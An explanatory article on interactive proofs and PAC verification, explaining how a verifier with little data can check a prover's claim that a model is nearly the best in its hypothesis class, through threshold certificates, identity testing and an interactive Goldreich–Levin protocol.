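# Interactive proofs and PAC verification of machine-learning claims

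## Interactive proofs, learning theory and hardness assumptions before 2020

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier does not trust the prover and has less computing power or less data. Theorists have studied interactive proofs since 1985, at first for mathematical statements. Since 2020 they have also designed them for claims about machine learning, such as that a trained model is accurate or that it treats two groups of people alike. The central notion in this newer work is PAC verification, an interactive proof that a proposed model is nearly as good as the best in some set of candidates. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", learning theory's standard for a learner.

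If a company claims that its model is 80% accurate, a buyer can easily check the figure by running the model on fresh labeled examples and counting the mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 740 examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the size of the model or its training set. In general, estimating the error rate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.

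Counting a model's correct answers can show that it is 80% accurate, but not whether 80% is good. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that errs on 15% of examples. It could be excellent or very poor compared with the alternatives, and it may be difficult to tell which when the set of alternatives is large and complicated. A buyer who pays for 80% accuracy when an equally simple model would reach 95% has made a bad bargain, and testing only the purchased model won't reveal this. A cryptographic proof that the company ran its training program as promised wouldn't reveal it either, because the company may have run the program on skewed data. The buyer could repeat the training at full cost or question the seller instead.

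### Interactive proofs

A conventional proof is a text that the reader checks alone. For example, writing down a route that passes through every town on a road map exactly once proves that such a route exists, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that a map has no such route. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, uses this example to explain why theorists looked for a more general kind of proof. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced one in 1985 in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. In their version, the recipient of the proof asks questions, flips coins to choose them, and accepts a very small chance of error.

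Two conditions define an interactive proof:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover convinces the verifier, whatever strategy it follows, except with small probability.

Soundness is the demanding condition because it covers every possible way of cheating, including ways nobody has thought of. It bounds the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. This is easy to confuse with the chance that an accepted claim is false, which also depends on how often provers lie.

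An example that Wang gives in general form shows how a challenge can expose a false claim. The squares of the numbers 1 to 6 leave remainders of 1, 2 and 4 when divided by 7, so 3 is not a square modulo 7. Suppose a prover claims this. The verifier secretly picks a number r from 1 to 6 and flips a coin, then sends the remainder of r² for heads or of 3r² for tails. The prover has to say how the coin landed. This is easy when the claim is true, because r² always leaves 1, 2 or 4 and 3r² always leaves 3, 5 or 6.

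Suppose a dishonest prover makes the same claim about 2, which is a square modulo 7 (3² is 9, which leaves remainder 2). Then r² and 2r² are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, so the number the verifier sends gives no information about the coin flip, even to a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover can only guess, and passes one round with probability 1/2 and m rounds with probability 1/2^m, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds. If an honest prover also sometimes fails, the verifier repeats the protocol and takes the majority result, and the error still shrinks exponentially. With a modulus of 7, the verifier could simply list the squares. The protocol is useful when the modulus is hundreds of digits long and the verifier doesn't know its prime factors, because nobody has published a fast way to check the claim without a prover in that case.

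Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE. This means that an efficient verifier, talking to a powerful enough prover, can check exactly those statements that a computer could settle using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. An amount is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial.

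Shamir's theorem places no limit on the prover's computing power. Two later refinements are important for machine learning, and the first concerns dishonest provers. A protocol is a *proof* if it is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, as in the example with squares, and an *argument* if it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Arguments can be shorter and require less computation, but they typically rely on the assumption that some problem is too hard for a dishonest prover to solve.

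The honest prover also needs to be efficient, because a company that sells models cannot do unlimited computation to back up a true claim. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2018) surveys protocols in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time, hardly longer than it takes to read the input. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced these doubly efficient proofs. A seller can feasibly produce such a proof, and a buyer can check it with less work than the seller did.

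This theory does not fully cover the buyer's problem. In the classical setting, both parties have the same input, such as a number or a map, and the only doubt is about what follows from it. But a machine-learning claim is about a distribution, the unknown source of future examples, and the verifier sees only a sample from it.

### Learning from examples

In 1984, Leslie Valiant gave the standard account of learning from a sample. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes it as follows. A learner receives examples drawn from an unknown distribution and labelled 0 or 1 by an unknown rule from a known class. The *loss* of a model is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution, so the buyer's 80% model has a loss of 0.20. Whatever the distribution, a PAC learner must output a model with loss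 at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a finite class of N models, (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) random examples are enough to rule out every model with loss above ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows because each such model agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and adding these probabilities over the class bounds the chance that any of them fits all the examples. For instance, there are about 3.5 billion rules of the form "this feature is present, and that one is absent, and …" over 20 yes-or-no features. About 500 examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that any rule that fits them all has a loss of at most 5%.

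The promise that some rule in the class fits perfectly is rarely realistic. It would also make the buyer's problem nearly trivial: if the best possible loss is zero, a small test sample shows how far a model falls short of it. Agnostic learning drops the promise. The labels may be noisy or follow no rule at all, and the learner only has to come close to the best member of a *hypothesis class*, the set of candidate models that serves as the standard of comparison. If L(h) is the loss of the model h, and L(H) the lowest loss that the class H allows, the requirement is

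L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of examples needed to learn a class depends on how rich the class is, as measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size d of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. For example, the class of rules that compare a weighted sum of n numerical features with a cut-off has VC dimension n + 1. Agnostic learning takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

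With 1,000 features and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, finding a nearly best model takes about 400,000 examples, while the buyer's test, which measures the loss of one given model, takes about 400. These differ by a factor of d, here 1,000. The buyer can easily estimate L(h), but the claim takes many examples to check because it also depends on L(H), the loss of the best model, which nobody has shown the buyer.

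### What kind of data, and how much

So far, every example has been drawn at random. Learning theory distinguishes three kinds of access to data, which differ in power and in the resources they require.

A stream of past cases provides *random examples*. With *membership queries*, the learner chooses an input and asks for its label. Getting the label may require running an experiment or paying an expert, and some of the chosen inputs may not resemble anything that occurs naturally. With *statistical queries*, which Michael Kearns introduced, the learner sees no individual examples. It names a yes-or-no property of labelled examples and receives the property's average over the distribution, correct to within a stated tolerance τ. About 1/τ² random examples are enough to answer one such query, so statistical queries give the learner no more than random examples do. They are useful because they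 make learning robust to noise. As Servedio explains, any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from random examples when some of the labels have been flipped at random.

Membership queries can greatly reduce the computation needed for learning. If a label depends on only k of n features, the known algorithms that learn from random examples, with no assumption about the distribution, take about n^k steps, which is little better than trying every set of k features. With queries, a learner can take two inputs that have different labels and run a binary search over the features where they differ to find one that affects the label. With 1,000 features, this search takes about ten queries. The total running time grows like 2^k times a polynomial in n.

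A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of its n input bits are 1. Noiseless random examples reveal the subset quickly, because each example gives a linear equation in the unknown bits that define the subset, and Gaussian elimination solves the system. Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from statistical queries. On uniformly random inputs, nearly all of the 2^n parities give almost the same answer to any one query, so an answer can rule out only about 1/τ² of them, where τ is the error allowed in each answer. The proof needs no unproved assumption, which is unusual in this field.

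A checker also needs less data to test a stated distribution than to learn an unknown one. Given a stated distribution over k outcomes, an *identity tester* draws samples from the real source. It must accept if the source matches the stated distribution and reject if the two differ by more than ε in the probability they give to some event. For a fixed ε, this takes about √k samples, whereas learning an unknown distribution takes about k.

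Checking a claim about a distribution can take fewer samples than learning the distribution, because the tester can count pairs of draws that match. If a million outcomes are equally likely, 10,000 draws contain about 50 matching pairs on average. If the source uses only half of the outcomes, they contain about 100. The tester can therefore tell the two cases apart even though it has never seen 99% of the outcomes. Goldwasser and colleagues report a similar gap for bell curves in n dimensions, where estimating the centre takes on the order of n/ε² samples and checking a stated centre takes on the order of √n/ε².

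This is encouraging for a verifier, since a prover can supply the description to be tested. But the test that uses few samples has no guarantee when the description is slightly wrong, and a tester that must also accept such descriptions needs almost as many samples as a learner.

### Hardness assumptions

The bound of d/ε² counts examples but not computing time. Even the class of all polynomial-size circuits can be learned from a polynomial number of examples if the learner may search for exponential time. To show that a class is hard to learn in reasonable time, theorists need a *hardness assumption*, an unproved statement that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem. Servedio explains that they need one because, if P equalled NP, every solution that is quick to check would also be quick to find, so an efficient algorithm could always find a model that fits the data. Proving that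 some reasonable class is hard to learn would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has done.

The most common assumption in work on PAC verification is that *learning parity with noise* (LPN) is hard. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) define the problem in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* using a random secret string s of n bits. Each example consists of a random n-bit string x and a label, which is the parity of the number of positions where both s and x have a 1, flipped with probability η, below one half. The search problem is to recover s, and the decision problem is to tell such examples from ones whose labels are uniformly random bits. An efficient algorithm for either problem yields one for the other.

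Without noise, this is the easy parity problem, which Gaussian elimination solves. A little noise ruins that method, because it keeps adding equations together and the errors accumulate. At noise rate η, the sum of k equations is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2η)^k)/2, so with 10% noise a sum of 20 equations is right only 50.6% of the time. A modest multiple of n examples is enough to determine the secret, but at a constant noise rate the best known algorithm for finding it takes time 2^O(n/log n). *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still lists a polynomial-time method as an open question.

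Membership queries, however, make the problem easy. The learner asks for the labels of a random x and of the same x with bit i changed. Without noise, the two labels would differ exactly when bit i of the secret is 1, so a majority vote over many such pairs recovers that bit despite the noise.

If LPN is hard, no efficient algorithm agnostically learns parities from random examples. Suppose such a learner existed. On LPN examples, it would have to return a model with loss close to η, well below one half, because the secret parity has loss η. If the labels were coin flips instead, no model could predict fresh labels correctly more than half the time. Testing the learner's output on fresh examples would therefore solve the decision problem, which contradicts the assumption that LPN is hard. Pseudorandom functions are easy to compute, but no efficient test can tell them from random ones. MIT's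 *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of argument to show that if such functions exist, some efficiently computable classes cannot be learned efficiently.

Such a theorem shows that anyone who could learn parities in this way could also solve learning parity with noise (LPN), but it does not show that LPN is hard. It also concerns how difficulty grows with the length of the secret, not the difficulty at any particular length. A 20-bit secret, for example, can be found by trying all of the roughly one million candidates. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), which derives its own hardness result from LPN, assumes that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability at all sufficiently large lengths. If someone found a fast algorithm for LPN, the theorem would remain true but would no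 longer give any reason to think that parities are hard to learn. Richer classes might still be hard to learn for some other reason.

The effect of a fast algorithm for LPN would depend on where a protocol uses the assumption that LPN is hard. If an argument's soundness rests on that assumption, the algorithm could let a dishonest prover convince the verifier of a false claim. If a proof is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, and the assumption only explains why the verifier could not learn the model alone, the proof would remain sound, though the verifier might no longer need the prover.

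## PAC verification is defined, 2020–2021

Goldwasser and colleagues defined PAC verification in 2020 and presented it at a theory conference in January 2021. They asked whether checking a learned model can take much less data than learning it. They had in mind both the buyer of a model and a scientist who wants to check a published finding with less new data than a full replication would take.

### The definition

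The setting has an unknown distribution of labelled examples, a hypothesis class H, a prover and a verifier. Each party has its own source of data about the distribution. In the simplest version, both draw random examples, and the prover draws more. The prover may also have a better kind of access, such as membership queries. Goldwasser and colleagues use these in a protocol for a broad class that includes small decision trees. The parties exchange messages, and then the verifier outputs either a model h or "reject". The prover's first message is usually its proposed model.

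The verifier wants a model that satisfies

L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε,

where L(h) is the loss of the model and L(H) the lowest loss in the class, as before. The factor α is at least 1. With α = 1 this is the requirement of agnostic learning. With α = 2 the model may have twice the loss of the best in the class, plus ε. For instance, if the best model in the class has a loss of 0.15 and ε is 0.02, the verifier may accept a loss of up to 0.17 when α = 1 and up to 0.32 when α = 2.

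A class is α-PAC verifiable if some verifier and some honest prover meet two conditions for every distribution and every choice of ε and δ:

- **Completeness:** after talking to the honest prover, the verifier outputs a model that satisfies the inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** whatever strategy a prover follows, the verifier outputs a model that violates the inequality with probability at most δ.

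Soundness must hold against provers with unlimited computing power, so these protocols are proofs and not just arguments. A dishonest prover may even know the distribution exactly, but it doesn't see the verifier's private examples. If it did, it could submit a model that had memorised their labels, which would pass any test on them.

In PAC verification, the honest prover must learn from data, and both it and the verifier must be efficient in running time and in the number of examples they use. Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur's 2018 work on interactive proofs about distributions instead allowed the honest prover to know the whole distribution.

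The verifier may reject a good model because the prover's supporting evidence was faulty, and it may accept a model from a prover that deviated from the protocol if the model is good enough.

Theorists still use this definition, with some variants. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, add a "testable" version for cases where the parties assume something about the input distribution, such as that it is a bell curve. The honest prover has to succeed only when the assumption is true, so the verifier may reject it otherwise. Soundness has to hold for every distribution, so the verifier is unlikely to accept a bad model even when the assumption is false.

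### A correct training run can produce a poor model

A proof that the company ran its training program as promised would not expose skewed data. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the model can be poor even if the data are fine and the company runs the program faithfully. Training changes a neural network in small steps, and it can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change helps even though a very different network would do much better. The proof of correct execution would still be valid, but a PAC verifier should reject the stuck network.

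PAC verification puts no condition on how the prover found the model. A model that the seller guessed or copied passes if its loss is close enough to the best in the class. A buyer who cares whether the seller trained on private medical records, for example, needs a different kind of proof.

Proofs of training are also slow to produce. Shafer (2023), in *Topics in the Theory of Learning*, noted that the best protocols for delegating computation were still too slow for heavy machine-learning work. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that proving every training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. They add that proofs of training do not directly certify how well a model does on unseen data. They propose that the seller instead prove how stable the model's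 training loss is when its weights change slightly, which takes about 89 minutes for the same network. This alternative still assumes that the seller cannot forge the training set. Stability tends to go with good performance on new data, but it does not bound the loss on that data.

Another option is to prove the model's score instead of its history. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test data, and the trainer proves the committed model's loss on them. Because the weights are already fixed, the trainer can't tune the model to the test. For language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds. I expect an auditor would find this useful, since it gives a reliable figure for L(h) while keeping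 the weights secret. But it gives no information about L(H), so the auditor still can't tell whether a much better model was available.

The buyer could deal with skewed data by supplying the data. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a protocol in which the verifier draws its own labelled examples and sends them to the prover. The prover returns a model and proves that its error rate on those examples is within ε/2 of the best in the class. The proof is about the result rather than the training run, so a model stuck in a local minimum with too high an error rate would not pass. With enough examples, every model's error rate on the sample is close to its true loss, so the returned model is also nearly the best on the whole distribution. This is a valid PAC verification protocol, but it needs about d/ε² examples, as many as learning does,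 so the verifier saves computing time but no data.

### When some model in the class is nearly perfect

Saving data is easy in the realizable case, where some model in the class makes no mistakes. L(H) is then zero, so the prover only has to show that its model's loss is at most ε.

If ε = 0.1, the verifier runs the proposed model on fresh examples and accepts if it gets at most 9% of them wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 examples are enough to estimate the loss to within 0.01 with 90% confidence. The verifier therefore accepts a model with a loss of 0.08 or less and rejects one with a loss above 0.10, each with probability at least 90%. If the loss is between 0.08 and 0.10, either outcome is acceptable, because the model is good enough.

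The figure of 15,000 is the same for every class, but learning takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, even in the realizable case, where d is the VC dimension. If d is one million, that is on the order of 10 million examples. Since d can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit here to how many more examples learning can require than verification.

The test needs the realizable assumption only for completeness. Soundness holds even if the assumption is false, because a model with a loss of at most 0.1 is always within 0.1 of the best in the class. But if the best model had a loss of 0.3, the verifier would reject every honest prover. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the test still works if the lowest loss in the class, L(H), is at most ε/2, here 0.05, since an honest prover can then find a model with a loss of at most 0.08.

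They also describe how to extend the easy case to labels that follow an exact rule outside the class. If the verifier is allowed to output a model from outside the class, the prover can send the rule, and the verifier needs only about 1/ε² examples to check that it has almost no loss. But the prover must be able to find the rule and describe it briefly, and the verifier must be able to compute it. With noisy labels, such a rule may not exist.

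### Certificates of loss

In the agnostic case, L(H) can be anything, so the verifier needs evidence that it is not much lower than L(h). A dishonest seller with a poor model has reason to exaggerate L(H), to make the model look good by comparison. Ruling this out requires a lower bound on L(H), which is a claim about every model in the class. An upper bound would be easy to prove, since one good model is enough.

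Goldwasser and colleagues have the prover supply a *certificate of loss*, which is evidence that every model in the class has a loss of at least some value ℓ. Their first example is the class of increasing thresholds. If a medical test gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, a model in this class labels patients at or above some cut-off as sick (1) and the rest as healthy (0).

Suppose that 15% of patients are sick but score below 0.4, and another 15% are healthy but score 0.6 or more. A cut-off of 0.4 or more misclassifies everyone in the first group, and a cut-off of 0.6 or less misclassifies everyone in the second. Every cut-off is in at least one of these ranges, so every model in the class has a loss of at least 0.15. The certificate consists of the two boundaries, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weight ℓ = 0.15. The verifier checks it by drawing fresh examples and counting how many fall into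 each group.

A cut-off between the boundaries, such as 0.5, gets both groups wrong and has a loss of at least 0.30. Whether that is a good model depends on the other 70% of patients, whom the certificate does not describe:

- If they are all sick and score above 0.6, the best model predicts that everyone is sick. Its loss is 0.15, half that of the cut-off at 0.5.
- If half of them are healthy and spread evenly among the low scorers, and half are sick and spread evenly among the high scorers, then no cut-off does better than 0.5, and the best loss is 0.30.

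The same certificate is valid in both cases, so a verifier that checks only the certificate and the proposed model's loss cannot distinguish them. If it rejected the cut-off at 0.5, it would reject an honest prover in the second case. It must therefore accept a model with up to twice the certified loss, which is why the guarantee has α = 2.

A factor of 2 is always enough, because a certificate for ℓ exists whenever the best loss is 2ℓ. Suppose the best cut-off t has a loss of 0.30, where 20% of patients are sick and score below t and 10% are healthy and score above it. The prover moves the left boundary down from t until only 15% of patients are sick and score below it. The other 5% are sick and score between the boundary and t. At least 5% of patients must be healthy and score in the same range, because otherwise moving the cut-off down to the boundary would reduce the loss. So the prover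 can move the right boundary down from t, without crossing the left one, until 15% of patients are healthy and score above it. The argument assumes that no single score has positive probability, and Goldwasser and colleagues treat discrete scores separately.

Using the certificate saves no data for a single threshold. The class has VC dimension 1, so the buyer could find a nearly best cut-off alone with about as many examples as checking the certificate requires.

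### Checking d thresholds with about √d examples

The saving appears when there are many thresholds. Suppose d hospitals use the same test, and a model can have a different cut-off for each. The class of such models has VC dimension d, so learning it takes on the order of d/ε² examples. A certificate now contains a pair of boundaries and a weight ℓᵢ for each hospital. Mistakes at different hospitals add up, so every model in the class has a loss of at least ℓ, the sum of the weights.

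With 10,000 hospitals and ℓ = 0.15, the average group has a weight of 0.000015. Even 100,000 examples would include only one or two patients from a typical group, far too few to check its weight. Estimating all the weights separately would take about as many examples as learning.

The verifier can use the identity tester described earlier to check whether the whole list of weights is right, without determining each one. The certificate divides all patients into 2d + 1 categories: a sick group and a healthy group for each hospital, and one category for everyone else. It also gives the probability of each category. In the example, the sick groups have a total probability of 0.15, the healthy groups another 0.15, and the remaining category 0.70. The verifier sorts its examples into the categories and tests whether they fit the certificate's probabilities, which takes a number of examples roughly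 proportional to √d.

The full protocol has a single message, from the prover to the verifier:

1. The prover learns a model with a loss within ε/6 of the best. It also finds a certificate whose total ℓ is at least half the best loss, and sends both.
2. The verifier estimates the model's loss to within ε/6 and rejects if the estimate is above 2ℓ + ε/3.
3. The verifier runs the identity test on the certificate and rejects if the test fails.

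With ℓ = 0.15 and ε = 0.06, the verifier accepts only if its estimate of the loss is at most 0.32, so the true loss is at most 0.33. The identity test ensures that the certificate overstates the best loss by at most ε/4, so every model in the class has a loss of at least 0.135. The definition allows a loss of up to twice the best loss plus ε, which is at least 2 × 0.135 + 0.06 = 0.33.

To let the verifier use fewer examples, the honest prover must use many more. An identity tester that uses few examples may reject a description that is only slightly wrong, so the errors in the prover's list must add up to no more than about 1/√d. The list covers about 2d groups, so each weight must be accurate to within about 1/d^1.5, which takes on the order of d³ examples. For 10,000 hospitals, ignoring ε and logarithms, the verifier needs about 100 examples, a learner about 10,000 and the honest prover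 about a trillion. The prover still counts as efficient because d³ is a polynomial, but few sellers could collect that much data.

The verifier's bound also grows quickly as ε shrinks. It is on the order of √d·log d/ε⁶, compared with d/ε² for learning. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the verifier's bound is smaller only once d reaches the tens of billions. Goldwasser and colleagues expected a better tester to reduce ε⁶ to ε². Later protocols for similar classes have approached or reached ε², and they do so without the factor of 2. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives a bound of √d/ε^2.5, and Bun and colleagues reach √d/ε² for rules made up of d intervals.

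### What learning and testing need without a prover

The verifier needs only √d examples, but its guarantee has a factor of 2 that the standard bound for learning does not. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for multiple thresholds, a learner allowed the same factor still needs at least on the order of d/log d examples. Estimating the best loss in the class without a prover, a task known as testing, also takes at least that many, so the verifier needs the prover for more than supplying the model.

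Their proof starts from a problem about counting species. Suppose a forest contains up to d species, each making up at least 1/d of the animals. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved in 2010 that telling whether few or many of the d possible species are present takes on the order of d/log d observations.

This problem can be turned into one about thresholds, with one segment of the number line for each species. To produce an example, we flip a coin. On heads, we observe an animal and put a 1-label on the left side of its species' segment. On tails, we pick a segment at random and put a 0-label on its right side. If a species is absent, its segment contains only 0-labels, and a cut-off at the far right has no error there. If the species is present, the 1-labels on the left have a probability of at least 1/(2d) and the 0-labels on the right have a probability of exactly 1/(2d). An increasing threshold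 must mislabel one side or the other, so its smallest possible error there is 1/(2d).

The best loss in the class is therefore the number of species present divided by 2d. An estimate of this loss also gives an estimate of the number of species, and each example uses at most one observation. So testing without a prover takes at least on the order of d/log d examples.

The same construction applies to learners whose loss may be up to twice the best possible loss, plus ε. If at most a quarter of the species are present, the best loss is at most 1/8, so with ε = 1/32 such a learner finds a model with a loss of at most 9/32. If at least three quarters are present, every model has a loss of at least 12/32. A few fresh examples are enough to estimate the model's loss and tell the two cases apart, so the learner must also have used on the order of d/log d examples.

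A prover helps because the verifier can then test a stated distribution instead of estimating an unknown quantity. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which a verifier that must output a member of the class needs almost as many examples as a learner.

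## Checking with random examples what must be learned with queries, 2020–2024

In the protocol for thresholds, both parties draw random examples, and the verifier needs fewer than the prover. Goldwasser and colleagues also asked whether the verifier could use a kind of data that is easier to get. In their second protocol, the prover can ask for the label of any input, while the verifier sees only random examples. For instance, a drug company may be able to run any experiment, while a regulator has only the records of past patients.

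### Functions built from a few parities

The protocol compares the verifier's model with functions that are sums of a few parities. For example, if inputs have four bits and the labels 0 and 1 are written as +1 and −1, the parity of bits 1 and 3 is +1 when an even number of those two bits are 1, and −1 otherwise, so it is +1 on 1011 and −1 on 0011. Each subset of the four bits has its own parity, so there are 16 parities, including the constant +1 for the empty subset.

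Every function that labels n-bit inputs is a weighted sum of the 2^n parities, in exactly one way. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

½χ₁ + ½χ₂ + ½χ₃ − ½χ₁₂₃,

where χ₁ is the parity of bit 1 alone and χ₁₂₃ is the parity of all three bits. On the input 011, the first three parities are +1, −1 and −1, and the last is +1. The sum is −1, which stands for the label 1.

The weights are the function's *Fourier coefficients*, and a function is *t-sparse* if at most t of them are nonzero. A single parity is 1-sparse, and the majority of three bits is 4-sparse. A decision tree that reads at most k bits before answering is 4^k-sparse, however long the input is.

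A coefficient is the share of inputs on which one parity agrees with the function, minus the share on which they disagree. The majority of three bits agrees with bit 1 on six of the eight inputs, so its coefficient for bit 1 is 6/8 − 2/8 = ½. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so a function has at most 1/τ² coefficients of size τ or more, which means at most 100 of size 0.1 or more.

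Anyone who knows which coefficients are large can estimate them from random examples. About 3,000 uniformly random examples are enough to estimate one coefficient to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the length of the input. Finding the large coefficients is hard because 100-bit inputs have 2^100 parities, or about 10^30, each with its own coefficient. More data would not help much. About 58,000 examples contain enough information to estimate every coefficient to within 0.05, but trying every parity would take far too long.

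If LPN is hard, no efficient algorithm can find the large coefficients from random examples alone. When the labels follow a secret parity with 10% errors, that parity has a coefficient of about 0.8 and all the others are close to zero, so finding the large coefficient means solving LPN. LPN has fresh errors in each example, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues assume that every input has one fixed label. This difference doesn't affect the hardness, because a feasible sample of 100-bit inputs almost never contains the same input twice.

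The attack on LPN that runs in time 2^O(n/log n) also needs about that many examples. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes an attack that needs only slightly more than n examples but takes longer, 2^O(n/log log n). In April 2026, *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* still described LPN as widely conjectured to be hard, even when only about one label in √n is wrong.

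### The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol

In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published an algorithm that uses membership queries to find all the large coefficients in polynomial time. The simple query method for LPN, which compares the labels of x and of x with bit i flipped, can fail at this task. For example, a parity that agrees with the labels on 55% of inputs has a coefficient of 0.1. The other 45% of labels disagree with the parity, so up to 90% of the pairs could contain a misleading label, and a majority vote over the pairs could give the wrong answer.

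Goldreich and Levin's algorithm asks for only one label in each pair and guesses the parity's value at the other input. A parity's values at two inputs determine its value at their sum, where inputs are added bit by bit without carrying. The values at m inputs therefore determine the values at all sums of those inputs, of which there are up to 2^m. The algorithm tries all 2^m combinations of guesses for the m inputs, and the right combination gives the correct value at every sum.

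The regulator cannot make queries, so in the interactive version the prover makes them. One round goes as follows:

1. The verifier takes m of its random examples, picks one of the n bit positions at random, and flips that bit in all m inputs.
2. It forms the set H of all sums of the flipped inputs. It sends the prover a randomly chosen description of H, which does not show which inputs it started from.
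3. For every member of H and every bit position, the prover flips that bit and sends back the label of the result. This makes n·2^m labels.
4. The verifier's original m inputs are among these, since flipping the same bit again restores them. The verifier looks them up and rejects if any label differs from the one it already has.
5. Otherwise, the verifier goes through all 2^m combinations of guesses for a parity's values on H. For each bit position, it takes a majority vote on whether flipping the bit changes the parity's value. The positions where the majority says yes form a subset, which it adds to a list of candidates. It also adds the complementary subset, to allow for parities that predict the opposite label.

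When the guesses are right, each vote in step 5 is correct whenever the label agrees with the parity, which happens here 55% of the time. With enough votes, the majority is very likely to be correct at every position.

The prover cannot tell the test inputs from the others, even if it has unlimited computing power and knows every label, so any lies it tells cannot depend on which inputs are tests. A uniformly random input is still uniformly random after one bit is flipped, so H gives no information about which position the verifier chose. Many different sets of m inputs could have produced the same H, all of them equally likely.

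Suppose inputs have 100 bits and the verifier wants every coefficient of size 0.1 or more. The bound that Goldwasser and colleagues prove then calls for m = 26 examples per round. Sort the prover's labels into 100 groups, one for each flipped position. Lies about up to 2.5% of a group do no harm, because at least 52.5% of the votes still tend to be correct. If the prover lies about more than 2.5% of some group, the verifier tests that group with probability 1/100. Any one of its test inputs then has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing a lie. The verifier therefore catches the prover with probability at least

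1/100 × 0.025 = 1/4,000

in each round. In general the bound is τ/4n. It counts only one of the 26 test inputs, so the true chance is higher.

The verifier catches a prover that lies too much in only one round in 4,000, so it repeats the procedure with fresh examples and merges the lists. For 95% confidence it needs about 17,000 rounds. A prover that lies too much in all but four rounds escapes detection with probability about 1.3%. If the prover is honest enough in five or more rounds, each of those rounds finds all the large coefficients with probability at least one half, so the merged list misses one with probability at most 1/32. The parties can run all the rounds at once, so they exchange only two messages.

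To turn the list into a model, the verifier estimates the coefficient of every listed parity from fresh random examples of its own and outputs the weighted sum. The prover cannot influence these estimates. If it adds useless parities to the list, they get weights near zero, so it can only do damage by leaving out a parity with a large coefficient, which the test inputs guard against.

The resulting model is nearly as good as the best t-sparse function, with no factor of 2. It may use more than t parities. Its output can be a number other than +1 or −1, so Goldwasser and colleagues measure its loss by average squared error.

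In the example, finding the list takes about 450,000 random examples from the verifier and more than 100 trillion labels from the prover. Both numbers are polynomial in n and 1/τ, but no drug company could run 100 trillion experiments. The verifier has to process all of those labels, so it computes at least as much as the prover, but it does not have to make the queries itself or search through 10^30 parities.

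### What the protocol assumes

The protocol does not rely on any hardness assumption, so a fast algorithm for LPN would not help a dishonest prover. The assumption that LPN is hard supports only the separate claim that the verifier could not have learned the model alone.

The protocol needs two assumptions about the data, and I think these limit its use more than LPN does. The first is that inputs are uniformly random bit strings. The queries in the Goldreich–Levin algorithm look uniformly random, so the test inputs must too. Real patients' records don't look random, so if a verifier hid them among random strings, the prover could recognise them, answer them honestly and lie about the rest.

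The second assumption is that each input has one fixed label. Suppose instead that each request for a label has a 10% chance of returning the wrong one, independently of other requests. An honest prover's labels would then differ from the verifier's 18% of the time, and the verifier would reject the prover almost immediately.

### Fewer examples, and richer classes

In this protocol, the number of random examples the verifier needs grows with the input length n. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* removes that dependence. To find the t largest coefficients to within ε, its verifier uses a number of random examples polynomial in t/ε, whereas the earlier bound was also polynomial in n. The prover still needs a number of queries that grows with n. The verifier needs so few examples because the prover tells it which parities have the largest coefficients, and it only has to check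 that none is missing.

The verifier first sorts all 2^n parities at random into a modest number of groups, so that any two large coefficients very likely land in different groups. It then estimates the largest coefficient in each group. The verifier rejects if a group containing none of the prover's parities has a coefficient clearly larger than the smallest coefficient among the prover's parities.

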